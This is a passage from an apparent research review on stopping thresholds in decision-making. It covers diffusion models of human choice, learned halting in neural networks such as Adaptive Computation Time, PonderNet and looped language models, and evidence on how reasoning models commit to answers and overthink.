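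Frank's experiment falls on both sides of this distinction. In a choice between the 80% and 70% symbols, two attractive responses compete, but the symbols are also close in value, since choosing the worse one reduces the chance of being correct by only 10 percentage points. People slowed down even though they had little to gain from picking the better symbol, perhaps because the brain can detect competition between responses before it knows how much depends on the choice.

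The Stroop task separates conflict from value more cleanly. A participant might see the word "red" in blue ink and have to name the ink colour. The word and the ink suggest different responses, but only one is right, and the payoff is the same as when they agree. *Dissociable influences of reward and punishment on adaptive cognitive control* used this task, and its fitted model had weaker drift and a higher threshold when the word and ink disagreed.

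A threshold could also change within a single decision, rising briefly when conflict appears and then falling if the conflict persists. This is consistent with the short window in which stimulation had an effect. It also fits the main result of *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Subthalamic Nucleus Does Not Affect the Decrease* (Leimbach, Georgiev and colleagues, 2018), that stimulation did not change the gradual fall in the threshold in a task without conflict, time pressure or reward. The brain may therefore use partly separate mechanisms to raise the threshold in response to conflict and to lower it over time.

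### How a wrong model can invent a threshold change

Researchers can't observe a threshold directly, so they infer it by fitting a model to people's choices and response times. If the model leaves something out, they may mistake the missing effect for an effect of the threshold. Ritz, Frömer and Shenhav (2026), in *Misspecified models create the appearance of adaptive control during value-based choice*, found this problem when they reanalysed an experiment by Vassena and colleagues (2020).

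In that experiment, 22 people made 160 choices between two pairs of abstract images, each image worth a known amount of money. They had three-quarters of a second to choose a pair, and then received the value of one of its images, picked at random. Vassena and colleagues fitted a diffusion model and concluded that people lowered their thresholds when the pairs were close in value, so that they would answer before the deadline.

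Ritz and colleagues got the same result with the same model, but it also predicted many more slow responses than people had given. They then changed the model in three ways. They let the more valuable image in each pair count for more, because the original study had found that people gave it about five times as much weight as the other. They also included the total value on offer, and let the threshold fall over time within each choice, at first in the same way for every choice. The falling threshold improved the fit most. In the best-fitting model, thresholds were no longer lower on harder choices and, if anything, were slightly higher.

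The original result can arise even if people never adjust their thresholds to the difficulty of a choice. Suppose the threshold falls in the same way during every trial. Evidence builds up more slowly on hard trials, so it meets the threshold later, when the threshold is lower. Fitting a model that assumes a constant threshold within each trial will then give a lower threshold estimate for hard trials than for easy ones.

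Ritz and colleagues demonstrated the mistake with simulated data. They built a model in which evidence for each option accumulates separately and the two totals suppress each other. Its threshold fell with time but did not depend on the options' values. This model fitted people's behaviour better than the best diffusion model did. When they fitted the fixed-threshold diffusion model to choices simulated with their own model, they again found lower thresholds on harder choices, even though the simulation made no such adjustment.

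Ritz and colleagues criticized a claim that people lower their thresholds on hard choices, and they cite the research on conflict as earlier evidence that people raise them. The error they describe makes thresholds on hard trials look too low, so it would tend to hide an increase caused by conflict. But other errors could create a false increase, so a fitted threshold on its own is weak evidence. The stimulation experiments provide stronger evidence because researchers changed brain activity and then measured the effect on people's decisions.

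Ritz and colleagues also point out that setting a threshold by the difference in value between two options is circular, because a person would need to know that difference first and would then have nothing left to decide. A rule based on conflict can avoid this problem, because a person can notice that two answers both seem well supported without knowing which is right.

### When mistakes cost money

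In the first experiment of *Dissociable influences of reward and punishment on adaptive cognitive control*, 32 people did the Stroop task in intervals of 8 to 12 seconds, answering as many items as they wanted. Before each interval, they saw whether a correct answer would earn 1 or 10 cents and whether a wrong one would lose 1 or 10 cents.

With the larger penalty, people answered more slowly and more accurately, and got fewer right answers per second. With the larger reward, they answered faster with about the same accuracy. As the previous section described, a higher threshold accounted for the extra caution in the fitted model. Yee, Prater Fahey and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with 94 people in a brain scanner (*Neurocomputational mechanisms underlying the distinct motivational influences of reward and punishment*). They found the same effects on thresholds and drift, although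 larger rewards now somewhat reduced accuracy. Participants also rated the task as harder when the penalty was larger, even though the proportion of conflicting items was the same.

People therefore raise their thresholds when the penalty for a mistake is larger, at least in this task. But the largest penalty was 10 cents, each answer took only a moment, and participants saw a cue showing the stakes in advance. A doctor deciding whether a headache needs urgent investigation has to judge both whether she is making a mistake and how serious it would be. These experiments can't show how well people judge the seriousness of a mistake for themselves, or how much they raise their thresholds when someone could be hurt.

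### When people weigh the evidence wrongly

In human reasoning, the drift often points towards the wrong answer, as in base-rate neglect. Suppose a person picked at random from a group of 995 lawyers and 5 engineers is described as "nerdy". Many people guess that the person is an engineer. But even if the word fitted engineers four times as often as lawyers, the odds would still be about 50 to 1 in favour of a lawyer.

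Beucler, Purcell and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Modeling of Heuristic and Base-rate Integration in Reasoning*, gave 151 people 240 problems of this kind. They separately varied the proportions of the two groups and the strength of the stereotype, which they measured with language models. In their diffusion model, the drift is a weighted sum of the two kinds of information. In the lawyer problem, someone who gave the proportions a tenth of their proper weight in log-odds would favour "engineer" by more than 2 to 1, so the evidence would drift steadily towards the wrong answer. About 54% of participants relied mainly on stereotypes, 17% mainly on the proportions, and 28% used both more evenly.

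In people who rely on stereotypes, the weighted evidence also determines how fast they respond and how confident they are. They answer quickly and confidently when the stereotype is strong, even if the answer is wrong given the proportions. They slow down when the two kinds of information, as they weigh them, nearly cancel out, which may happen even when one answer is clearly more likely. *Thinking in Vain*, a fuller account of the study, concludes that biased reasoners deliberate too little on the problems where it would help most and too much on problems where it wouldn't help.

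The model also predicts that greater caution will bring sharply diminishing gains in accuracy. Suppose that someone's evidence points to the right answer on 70% of problems and, equally strongly, to the wrong one on the other 30%. Consider two thresholds that would give 88% and 98% accuracy if the evidence always pointed the right way. By the formulas in the previous section, moving from the lower to the higher threshold would raise their accuracy only from 65% to 69%, while making the average decision about two and a half times as long. No threshold could raise it above 70%. On the misleading problems, more caution would make errors more likely.

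*Thinking in Vain* tested the prediction on pooled data from 2,428 participants in other reasoning experiments. Thinking longer did not lead highly biased people to correct substantially more errors. The prediction depends on how strongly a person's drift is biased, so this result doesn't mean that deliberation is useless for everyone. Of two people facing the same problem with the same stakes, one may need more time, while the other may need to give the proportions more weight.

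A person's confidence may not show which remedy they need. An earlier version of the paper reports that, in its model, strongly biased reasoners make more high-confidence errors. If told to think longer whenever they felt unsure, they would skip many of the answers that most need checking.

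## Networks trained to decide when to halt

Researchers can only infer a person's stopping threshold from behaviour, but they can build a stopping rule into a neural network and train it with the rest of the network. In learned halting, an idea older than reasoning models, the network uses its internal state to decide when to stop computing. This happens inside the network, unlike cutting short a written reasoning trace. Researchers can use learned halting to test whether training produces anything like a threshold, and whether that threshold could respond to stakes.

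### Adaptive Computation Time

A recurrent network applies the same weights repeatedly, updating an internal state each time. Normally it makes one update per input. In *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Graves (2016) let the network make several updates per input and learn how many to make.

After each step *n*, an extra output, the halting unit, gives a number *h*ₙ between 0 and 1. The network adds these numbers and stops at the first step, *N*, where the sum reaches 1 − *ε*. Graves set *ε* to 0.01 so that a large first value could end the computation after one step.

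Each step also produces a provisional output, and the final output is their weighted average. Every step before the last has weight *h*ₙ, and the last step has the remainder *R* as its weight, so that the weights add up to 1.

Suppose the network has to say whether a row of digits contains an odd number of ones, and it does.

| Step | Halting unit | Running sum | Weight | Probability given to "odd" |
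|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.90 |

The sum passes 0.99 at step 3, so the network stops there. The first two steps used 0.4 of the weight, leaving a remainder of 0.6 for step 3. The final output is 0.1 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.60 + 0.6 × 0.90 = 0.77, lower than the 0.90 from the last step alone.

With no limit, the network would tend to compute for as long as possible, because more steps help it avoid errors. Graves therefore added a ponder cost, *N* + *R*, to the quantity that training minimises:

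loss = *L* + *τ*(*N* + *R*)

Here *L* is the prediction loss and *τ* is the time penalty. In the example, *L* is −ln 0.77, or 0.26, and the ponder cost is 3.6, which adds 0.036 if *τ* is 0.01. *N* jumps between whole numbers, so training can't adjust it smoothly and adjusts *R* instead. Raising the first halting value from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers *R* from 0.6 to 0.5. The network still takes three steps, but if the early values keep rising, their sum will eventually reach 0.99 at step 2.

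Graves tested the method on odd-or-even problems with up to 64 digits. An ordinary network got almost 40% wrong, compared with 50% for guessing. With adaptive computation and a time penalty of 0.03 or less, the average error was below 5%, and the more successful networks took more steps when there were more digits. But the ordinary network took only one step, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of choosing when to stop from the benefit of computing for longer.

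A test on Wikipedia text reveals more about what the halting unit had learned. The network, which predicted one character at a time, used extra steps at the spaces between words and at the ends of sentences. It used no extra steps on ID numbers, which were very hard to predict but which more computation couldn't have made easier. The halting unit had learned to respond to something other than uncertainty, as a good stopping rule must when some uncertainty comes from missing information.

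### PonderNet

Graves's networks were very sensitive to *τ*, and he had to choose it by hand. Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021), in *PonderNet*, made halting a matter of probability. At each step the network gives a probability *λ*ₙ of stopping now, assuming it hasn't stopped already. The probability of stopping at exactly step *n* is therefore

*p*ₙ = (1 − *λ*₁) × … × (1 − *λ*ₙ₋₁) × *λ*ₙ.

If the values are again 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7, the network stops at step 1 with probability 0.1, at step 2 with probability 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, and at step 3 with probability 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.441. With a limit of four steps, the remaining probability, 0.189, goes to step 4. After training, the network stops at random with these probabilities and returns the output of the step where it stops.

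The training loss is

Σ *p*ₙ*L*ₙ + *β* × KL(*p* ‖ *p*_G),

where *L*ₙ is the prediction loss at step *n*. The first term is the expected loss over all the possible stopping times. The second measures how far the stopping probabilities are from a geometric prior, *p*_G, which has the same chance of stopping at every step. A chance of 0.2, for example, gives an average of five steps. The constant *β* sets how strongly training pulls towards the prior.

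Graves's method computes the loss on the average of the steps' outputs, whereas PonderNet computes a loss for each step's output and averages the losses. Suppose the right answer is 5 and two equally weighted steps output 2 and 8. Their average is 5, so Graves's loss is zero even though both outputs are wrong, while PonderNet penalises both.

This makes training more stable because every step gets its own feedback, and training can calculate exactly how changing the halting probabilities affects the expected loss. Graves's time penalty acts only through the remainder, which gives a biased estimate of how halting affects that penalty. The prior also helps by keeping some probability on every stopping time, so training continues to explore alternatives.

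On the odd-or-even problem, Banino and colleagues found that Graves's method worked for only a few values of *τ*, and that its results varied widely between runs. PonderNet failed only when the prior averaged about one step. With a prior of ten steps, it learned to use about three. After training on rows of up to 48 digits, PonderNet was almost perfect on rows of 49 to 96, using about five steps. Graves's method did no better than chance on these longer rows.

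PonderNet uses a prior on the number of steps instead of a penalty for each one. The prior discourages stopping unusually early as well as unusually late, so it works roughly like a target length.

### Looped language models

Some language models now build on both methods. A looped, or recurrent-depth, language model runs each token through the same block of layers several times, so it can do more computation without writing more text. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) released Ouro, a family of these models with up to four loops. An exit gate gives a stopping probability after each loop, as in PonderNet, and the model is meant to stop once the cumulative probability reaches a chosen level, *q*.

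The researchers first trained the gate and the model together, with a loss term that favoured spreading the stopping probability across loops. Without this term, the probability tends to concentrate on the deepest loop, because that loop predicts best and so gets more probability and therefore more training, which improves it further. The researchers then froze the model and trained only the gate, teaching it to continue if another loop cut the prediction loss by more than 0.005 and to exit otherwise.

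That figure was the same for every token. The target was also soft, since by the published formula the gate should still continue with probability 0.44 after a loop that brought no improvement. A loop that made the prediction worse counted as zero improvement, so the gate got no extra signal to avoid overthinking.

Researchers disagree about how well Ouro's exits follow difficulty. *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs* (2026) reports that most tokens exit after two or three loops, depending on *q*, and at a similar depth to their neighbours. It argues that this undermines the claim that exits follow difficulty. *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (2026) nevertheless found the gate useful on a set of school mathematics problems, where Ouro was more accurate with it than with a fixed number of loops, at every average depth.

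Wu, Heo and Tan (2026), in *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?*, measured the contribution of halting more directly by training their own models with up to eight loops. When the loss applied to an average over loops, as in Graves's method, the stopping probabilities implied an average of fewer than four loops, but tokens ran for 7.6 to 7.9. If a token stops only when the cumulative stopping probability reaches 90%, it will run all eight loops whenever more than 10% of the probability is on the last one, however low the average.

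Scoring every loop separately, with a strong prior towards early stops, brought the actual number of loops down to about three. These models predicted text slightly better than a model with no halting mechanism that ran for the same number of loops. When Wu and colleagues shuffled the loop counts among the tokens, about two-fifths of this lead disappeared, which suggests that this portion came from giving the right tokens more loops. The rest came from working better with few loops in general, and much of that disappeared when the researchers also trained the comparison model on fewer loops.

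The savings were even smaller in practice, because companies usually run many conversations through a model together, and the whole batch has to wait for its slowest token. With 32 sequences at once, the average rose from three loops to between 4.4 and 4.7, which eliminated most of the lead.

A learned gate may not be necessary. Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, point out that a gate's probabilities determine both when the model stops and how much each loop counts during training. When they trained small models on arithmetic with fixed weights for each loop, simple confidence rules often matched or beat learned gates. Pagadala (2026), in *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?*, trained a new stopping predictor for Ouro and tested it on 8,517 multiple-choice questions. The predictor had no demonstrable advantage over an untrained rule that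 stops when the answer probabilities change little between loops. Pagadala also found that Ouro's released code always runs all four loops and then picks one to read from, so its exits save no computation.

### Learning from what happens next

In *Learning When to Think*, Salla and Stepputtis (2026) trained a gate on the consequences of acting, rather than on prediction errors like the gates described above. Their system mostly controls simulated robots and agents in mazes. Before each action, it can refine its internal representation up to eight times. Reinforcement learning uses the resulting reward to adjust both which action the system takes and when it stops refining, and a penalty discourages extra steps.

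They also describe the ideal stopping rule. Let *W*_d be the value of stopping at depth *d*, and *c* the cost of one more step. The value of the best policy from depth *d* onwards is

*F*_d = max(*W*_d, *F*_{d+1} − *c*),

and at the last depth it is simply *W*_d. The calculation works backwards from there. Suppose the values at three depths are 0, 0 and 3, and each step costs 1. Then *F*₃ = 3, *F*₂ = max(0, 3 − 1) = 2, and *F*₁ = max(0, 2 − 1) = 1. At depth 1 it is better to continue, though the next step by itself achieves nothing. A rule that stopped as soon as one step failed to pay for itself would miss the gain at depth 3. Such a rule is only safe when each step is worth no more than the one before. Long calculations often break that condition.

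The recursion requires the value at every later depth, which a real system doesn't have in advance. Salla and Stepputtis's system has to learn from experience when stopping tends to be worthwhile, without calculating those values.

A constant penalty per step can still lead to very different amounts of computation in different situations. In one of their examples, extra steps add nothing in three of four equally common situations, while in the other, each of the first four steps adds 0.25. For any penalty between 0 and 0.25, the best policy takes one step in the easy situations and four in the hard one, achieving the full value of 1 with an average of 1.75 steps. A policy that can't distinguish the situations achieves only 0.86 with the same average.

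The measured gains were much smaller. Across 12 tasks, the system averaged 3.3 steps. It earned more reward than a policy with the best fixed number of steps on seven tasks, though only three of those differences were statistically significant. It earned less on four tasks and tied on one. On a task where a simulated robot arm had to pick up a cube, the system scored 0.493, compared with 0.491 for a policy that always took four steps and 0.474 for one that always took eight.

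Salla and Stepputtis also trained versions with and without adaptive stopping. On the cube task, adaptive stopping raised the score by about 0.05, but this figure includes the benefit of extra computation, because the versions with it took more than three steps per action and those without it took only one. A separate test held the amount of computation constant by removing the same total number of steps either from the decisions where the system had used the most steps or from randomly chosen ones. Cutting from the longest decisions reduced the reward by 0.012 more on average than cutting at random, across the nine tasks where the system had beaten its eight-step-budget baseline. The system had therefore learned a little about where computation matters.

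Adaptive stopping made almost no difference on a block-stacking task with rare mishaps, perhaps the closest of the 12 tasks to a high-stakes setting. A policy that always took one step did better on this task than the full system.

### Where stakes could enter the loss

Graves's running total, which climbs to 0.99, only superficially resembles evidence reaching a threshold in the diffusion model. The total can only rise and doesn't favour any answer, whereas evidence in the diffusion model moves towards one answer or the other and can reverse. Nor does a total of 0.99 mean 99% confidence.

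Graves's *τ* is better compared with the penalty on time in the diffusion model, where the best threshold minimises *k* × time + *C* × error rate. Here *k* is the penalty per unit of time and *C* the penalty for an error. Dividing by *C* leaves the error rate plus *k*/*C* times the time, so *τ* corresponds to *k*/*C*. Using one *τ* for every input assumes that all errors are equally serious relative to time. Graves noted that there should be a more principled way to choose *τ* if time and error could be expressed in the same units, such as money.

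A developer could instead give each input *x* its own cost of error, *C*(*x*), and train the network to minimise

*C*(*x*) × Σ *p*ₙ*L*ₙ + *τ* × Σ *n* *p*ₙ.

The second sum is the expected number of steps. When *C*(*x*) is higher, smaller improvements justify another step. In PonderNet, the prior would also have to change with the stakes, or it would pull deliberation on high-stakes questions back towards the usual length. Ouro would only need to multiply the improvement by *C*(*x*) before comparing it with 0.005. Salla and Stepputtis's method could include stakes in the reward.

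Some wrong answers are worse than others. Telling a parent that two medicines are safe together when they aren't is usually worse than the opposite mistake. Accounting for this by giving extra weight to training examples where the right answer is "unsafe" distorts the network's confidence. If those examples count ten times as much, a network that should output a 10% chance of danger will learn to output about 53%. A weight that depends only on the question doesn't have this effect. It would therefore be safer to leave the prediction loss unchanged and use the severity of particular errors only to train the gate.

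The training data would need a measure of how much harm an error on each question would cause, and the input would need some clue to that harm. Without a clue, the network can only learn the average harm for questions that look alike. The same question should also appear at different stakes, such as in a quiz and a message from a worried parent. Otherwise the network might learn to compute longer whenever a medicine is named. Serious errors would have to be common enough in training for the network to learn from them. Looped language models raise a further difficulty, because the gate acts on single tokens while harm comes from whole answers. In "give the child 5 ml", a wrong number matters far more than a wrong verb, but the usual loss doesn't reflect that.

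It would be simpler to leave the network unchanged and raise *q* for important requests. Zhu and colleagues suggest that developers could set *q* separately for each task. But a setting that works on familiar questions may fail on others. Pagadala chose thresholds for his stopping predictor that were meant to lower accuracy by at most one percentage point. On questions about social situations, which were not used to develop the predictor, it stopped too early and accuracy fell by 3.3 points.

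## What happens to an answer as a model reasons

In the diffusion model, evidence builds up in small steps, and deliberation ends when it reaches a threshold. If a reasoning trace works the same way, support for one answer should grow gradually, and the trace should end soon after that support becomes strong. Researchers can check both predictions by interrupting a trace after any sentence to see what the model would answer.

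### Forced completion

Suppose a trace has 50 sentences. In a method called forced completion, a researcher cuts the trace after the first sentence, inserts the marker that ends the thinking, adds the opening words of an answer, such as "The final answer is", and records how the model continues. She repeats this with cuts after each later sentence, and also makes the model answer with no trace. This gives her 51 answers, each with a probability, which she can plot against the position of the cut.

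Lanham and colleagues used such cuts in 2023 to test whether models' answers depended on their written reasoning. According to *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026), they found that the answer often stayed the same after a cut, especially in larger models.

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, applied the method to four kinds of task: multiple-choice questions, mathematics problems with numerical answers, writing a search query, and choosing a software tool. They tested four models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Answers often changed for a sentence or two and then changed back, so the researchers also counted switches after smoothing, which ignores any answer that doesn't last for several sentences. These are the smoothed results for Qwen3-4B, the smallest model, followed by those for GPT-OSS-20B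 at high effort:

| Task | Traces with no switch | Switches per trace | Share of tokens after the last switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 67% / 64% | 0.61 / 0.63 | 43% / 46% |
| Numerical answer | 24% / 15% | 1.64 / 2.35 | 52% / 52% |
| Search query | 63% / 97% | 0.41 / 0.03 | 45% / 29% |
| Tool choice | 99% / 96% | 0.02 / 0.08 | 57% / 55% |

Datta and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B's answer changed on only 32% of queries overall, but that average combines very different tasks. The model almost never changed its choice of tool, but it changed its answer at least once on about three-quarters of the mathematics problems. After its last change of answer, it generated another 760 tokens on average. On three much harder benchmarks, including problems from the 2026 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, between 32% and 67% of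 the tokens came after the last change.

These later tokens aren't necessarily wasted. Someone reading a trace as the model writes it can't know whether the latest switch will be the last. A check can also be worth making even if it doesn't change the answer. If a shopkeeper adds up a bill twice and gets the same total, the second addition was unnecessary only in hindsight. It might have raised her chance of being right from 90% to 99%. If an error loses 20 points and a right answer earns 1, the threshold for answering is about 95%, so she would abstain after the first addition but answer after the second.

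### Sudden jumps

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) tracked both the answer and its probability. They tested GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma-4-26B on two sets of mathematics problems, a set of logic puzzles and the graduate-level science questions in GPQA-Diamond. The probability of the final answer usually rose suddenly. On one of the mathematics sets, GPT-OSS-20B's confidence was mostly near its level with either no trace or the full trace. In the median trace, the largest increase from a single sentence was 4.6 times the next largest.

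Scalena and colleagues call the sentence with the largest increase the commitment boundary. Its position depended more on the model than on the task. Gemma typically reached it 13% to 23% of the way through the trace, and GPT-OSS-20B 43% to 68%. But *Reasoning Theater* (2026), which also used forced answers, found that models settled early mainly on easy questions.

Scalena and colleagues tested whether the text after the boundary mattered by changing numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's traces on AIME problems, shifting each by between 1 and 5. When they changed a fifth of the numbers before the boundary and made the model answer at that point, it kept its original answer 61% of the time. When they instead changed a fifth of the numbers after the boundary, it kept its answer 95% of the time. They conclude that the later text has little or no influence, which seems a bit too strong because changing half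 of the later numbers altered the answer in 28% of cases.

The study also kept only traces that raised the probability of the correct answer by at least 0.5. This excluded questions the model could already answer without reasoning, and traces that found the right answer and then abandoned it. The results therefore describe successful reasoning and can't show how often a model abandons a right answer.

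Even successful traces often passed through wrong answers. These wrong answers had an average probability of 0.69, so a rule that stopped reasoning at 65% confidence could have ended on many of them. Traces that included them were more than twice as long as those that went directly to the final answer. When GPT-OSS-20B attempted the same problem several times, it tended to make the same wrong guesses. In the median comparison between two attempts, 71% of all the intermediate guesses appeared in both.

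Models don't always commit to an answer early. In an experiment in *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), accuracy was 1.5% when the model saw only the question, and fewer than 4% of the eventual correct answers were available after the first reasoning step. Accuracy then rose gradually with each further step. This shows that the intermediate steps were necessary, but it doesn't show that support for the answer grew gradually within each trace, because average accuracy would also rise gradually if each trace jumped from wrong to right at a different step.

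### What a forced answer measures

Forcing a model to answer partway through its reasoning can make it look less capable than it is. Halfway through a long multiplication, it may give the wrong product, though it would almost certainly have reached the right one if allowed to continue. Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026) therefore let the model finish in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*. At regular points in a trace, they generated 16 separate continuations and counted how many ended in each answer.

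This measures how likely the trace is to end in a given answer, not how well the evidence so far supports that answer. Suppose three-quarters of all possible continuations end in the answer 18. The next sentence may raise or lower that share, but averaged over all the sentences the model might write next, it must still be three-quarters. The measure therefore has no average drift, by construction, even if the reasoning is steadily uncovering the truth.

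Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues tested sixteen models on four benchmarks and found more variation between traces from the same model on the same task than between models or between tasks. The most accurate model-task combinations switched answers less often than average and committed to an answer earlier. However, most of the models were from 2024 or earlier, and no trace was longer than 600 tokens.

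A forced answer also depends on how much the model can write after its reasoning is cut off. In *Stop Spinning Wheels*, Wei, Pang and colleagues (2025) ended reasoning traces at different lengths and let models write full answers. They distinguish three stages. When the trace is very short, the answer is also short and often wrong. With a somewhat longer trace, the model makes up for the missing reasoning by writing a longer answer, and accuracy starts to improve. With an even longer trace, the answer becomes short and stable, and more reasoning adds little.

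Wei and colleagues call the start of this last stage the Reasoning Completion Point. It usually comes when the model has worked through the problem once and stated a definite answer. It may come later than the first point at which cutting the reasoning short gives a right answer, since the model may still do some of the necessary reasoning after the cut. They marked this point by hand in traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B on 2024 AIME problems and found no clear pattern in where it fell.

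To find the point automatically, they tracked how highly the model ranked the marker that ends its thinking among candidates for the next token. One of their rules stops the trace when the marker enters the top five. With these rules, Qwen3 models used over 30% fewer tokens on average on two years of AIME problems and GPQA-Diamond, with about the same accuracy or slightly better.

### Building a total from the letters

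The letter-counting experiment by Xue and colleagues is the closest counterpart to the tasks psychologists use to study evidence accumulation. Direct answers depended too heavily on the last few letters, and reasoning largely corrected this. Reasoning may have helped because the model keeps a running count as the letters arrive and needs the reasoning trace only to use it, or because the model has no reliable count until it writes one.

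Xue and colleagues examined attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier tokens when it generates a new one. When the model answered, its attention to the original letters was concentrated on the first and last ones, with or without a reasoning trace. In the traces they examined closely, the final answer also drew on counts that the model had written down while reasoning. This supports the second explanation but isn't conclusive, because these traces were few and selected.

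A person watching moving dots takes in evidence as it arrives. In the letter-counting task, the model had all the evidence before it began reasoning, and the reasoning converted that evidence into a usable form. After a careful count, counting again can catch a mistake but adds no new evidence.

Confidence could also rise even when the evidence did not improve. In a second experiment, the models played ten games in a row without a reasoning trace and learned after each game whether they had been right. As the games went on, they performed worse, relied more on recent letters, and became more confident.

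### How much longer thinking helps

The best evidence for longer thinking comes from comparing the same model at different effort settings. Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026), in *GIM*, tested 11 models this way on 820 new problems, which mostly require combining several kinds of reasoning rather than specialist knowledge. They measured the models' ability on a log-odds scale that accounts for each problem's difficulty.

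Moving from low to high effort raised Claude 4.6 Opus by 0.92 on this scale, GPT-5.4 Mini by 0.74, and GPT-5 by 0.62. On a problem where log-odds rise one for one with ability, a gain of 0.92 would raise a score of 50% to about 71.5%. The best and worst systems on the leaderboard were about 3 apart, so the effort setting can matter as much as the choice of model. But the gains shrank at the highest effort settings, and going from high to extra-high raised GPT-5.4 Pro by only 0.012, well within the margin of error.

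The benefit also depended on the kind of problem. Raising effort from medium to high added an average of 0.26 on logical reasoning and 0.22 on quantitative reasoning, but only about half as much on questions that required world knowledge. That makes sense, since a model can find a missing step in a proof by thinking, but usually can't recover a fact it never learned.

These results support raising effort when stakes are high, at least on reasoning problems and below the highest settings. But they are averages, and longer thinking can do harm on some questions even when the average improves.

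### Overthinking

Chen, Xu and colleagues introduced the term "overthinking" for reasoning models in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (December 2024), which studied models similar to OpenAI's o1. According to *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, these models used up to 1,953% more tokens than ordinary models on trivial arithmetic. Their first solution was correct in more than 92% of cases, but later solutions took up about 40% of the tokens, so the main problem in that study was wasted computation.

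Overthinking can also reduce accuracy. *Know When to Stop* (Lee, Dai and colleagues, 2026) defines answer drift as reaching the right answer during a trace but ending with a wrong one. It gives two examples from the 2025 AIME in which a small Nvidia model reached the right answer several times, kept checking it, and ran out of tokens before giving a final answer. Stopping the trace after the model reached the right answer any of those times would probably have produced a correct final answer.

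They also found that longer traces were much less accurate. On hard problems, the Nvidia model was right 88% of the time when it used fewer than 2,000 tokens, but 0.6% of the time when it used between 10,000 and 25,000. A model that is stuck tends to write more, so the extra tokens may not have caused the errors. Lee and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing right and wrong traces of similar length. Among the shortest traces, the wrong ones recalculated the same numbers about three times as often. But repeated calculation may be a symptom of being stuck as well as a cause of failure.

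A more direct test is to discourage drift and see whether accuracy improves, and the results are mixed. Lee and colleagues trained the model by rewarding the parts of a trace that led to a right answer and penalising the parts that led away from one. This raised average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks from 58.1% to 59.5% when added to the better of two standard training methods. But on the 2025 AIME, where drift was most common, accuracy fell from 50.3% to 47.5%. With the other training method, accuracy on that exam rose by 1.8 points.

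### Biases that more thinking doesn't remove

*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) studied judgements in 30 management scenarios, rather than mathematics problems, which have answers that a model can check. Each scenario had two versions that differed only in an irrelevant detail. In an anchoring scenario, for example, one version included an arbitrary number before the request for an estimate. The study measured bias by how far the detail shifted the model's choice on a numbered scale.

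Kraishan ran the test on seven models, four of which could reason at length, in 12,350 calls. None of the four became reliably less biased as it thought for longer. Of the six biases, only anchoring clearly appeared in the same direction as in people, and most of the others tended to go the opposite way. Telling the models to restate the scenario's numbers before answering reduced anchoring on all five anchoring items, but five is too few for a statistically reliable result. As with people who neglect base rates, changing how a model treats the evidence may help more than giving it more time.

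Reasoning lengths in the study covered a narrower range than the token limits. GPT-5.1 used about 117 reasoning tokens whether its limit was 1,024 or 8,192. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 620 at the highest limit, and DeepSeek-R1 exceeded the lowest limit in 79% of calls. Kraishan therefore compared bias with the number of tokens each model actually used. The results are weak evidence of what would happen with tens of thousands of tokens.

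### Which assumptions of the diffusion model hold

On many problems with checkable answers, more reasoning moves models towards the right answer on average, so the assumption of a helpful drift holds in that limited sense. But the assumption that the steps of a trace are independent pieces of evidence is clearly false.

A language model generates each new token from all the earlier ones, so if it misreads a number early in its reasoning, it may still be relying on the mistake many sentences later. A check that uses the same misread number will appear to confirm the answer while adding almost no evidence.

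This dependence may also contribute to models' tendency to become surer of their initial leaning, which He and colleagues found in 51 of their 54 set-ups with step-by-step reasoning. When the starting belief was 10 percentage points higher, the next change was typically about 0.7 points more favourable to it. This effect is small at each step but can add up over a long trace. Telling the models to think critically barely reduced the average effect.

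The number of tokens is also a poor measure of how much useful computation a model has done. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, compared the internal states of nine models with their written reasoning. At each step, they estimated whether the model already gave the right answer a probability above 0.3, and checked whether it had stated that answer in the text yet. The internal estimate and the text agreed on only 61.9% of steps. In most of the mismatches, the internal estimate was barely changing while the text continued. Because the method tracked only the right answer, it would miss early commitment to a wrong one.

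Wang (2026) argues in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* that researchers should separate the effects of the written text, the model's internal states and the amount of computation. A longer trace usually changes all three, so an improvement in accuracy doesn't show which one caused it.

Traces also don't end when support for an answer becomes strong, but often continue for hundreds of tokens. The sudden jumps suggest instead that the model searches until it finds a decisive step. *Mean-Field Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) develops a theory of this general kind, treating reasoning as the discovery of clues.

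A simple calculation shows how stakes would matter in such a search. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the model can only guess between them until it finds a step that settles the question. In half of all traces it can never find the step, and in the rest it finds it at a constant average rate of once per thousand tokens. The model loses 1 point for every thousand tokens it uses, and a wrong answer scores *C* points less than a right one.

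If the model has searched for *t* thousand tokens without success, the chance that its trace can still find the step has fallen to 1/(1 + *e*^*t*). Finding it would raise the probability of a right answer from 0.5 to 1, which is worth *C*/2 points. The model should therefore give up and guess when

(*C*/2) / (1 + *e*^*t*) = 1, or *t* = ln(*C*/2 − 1).

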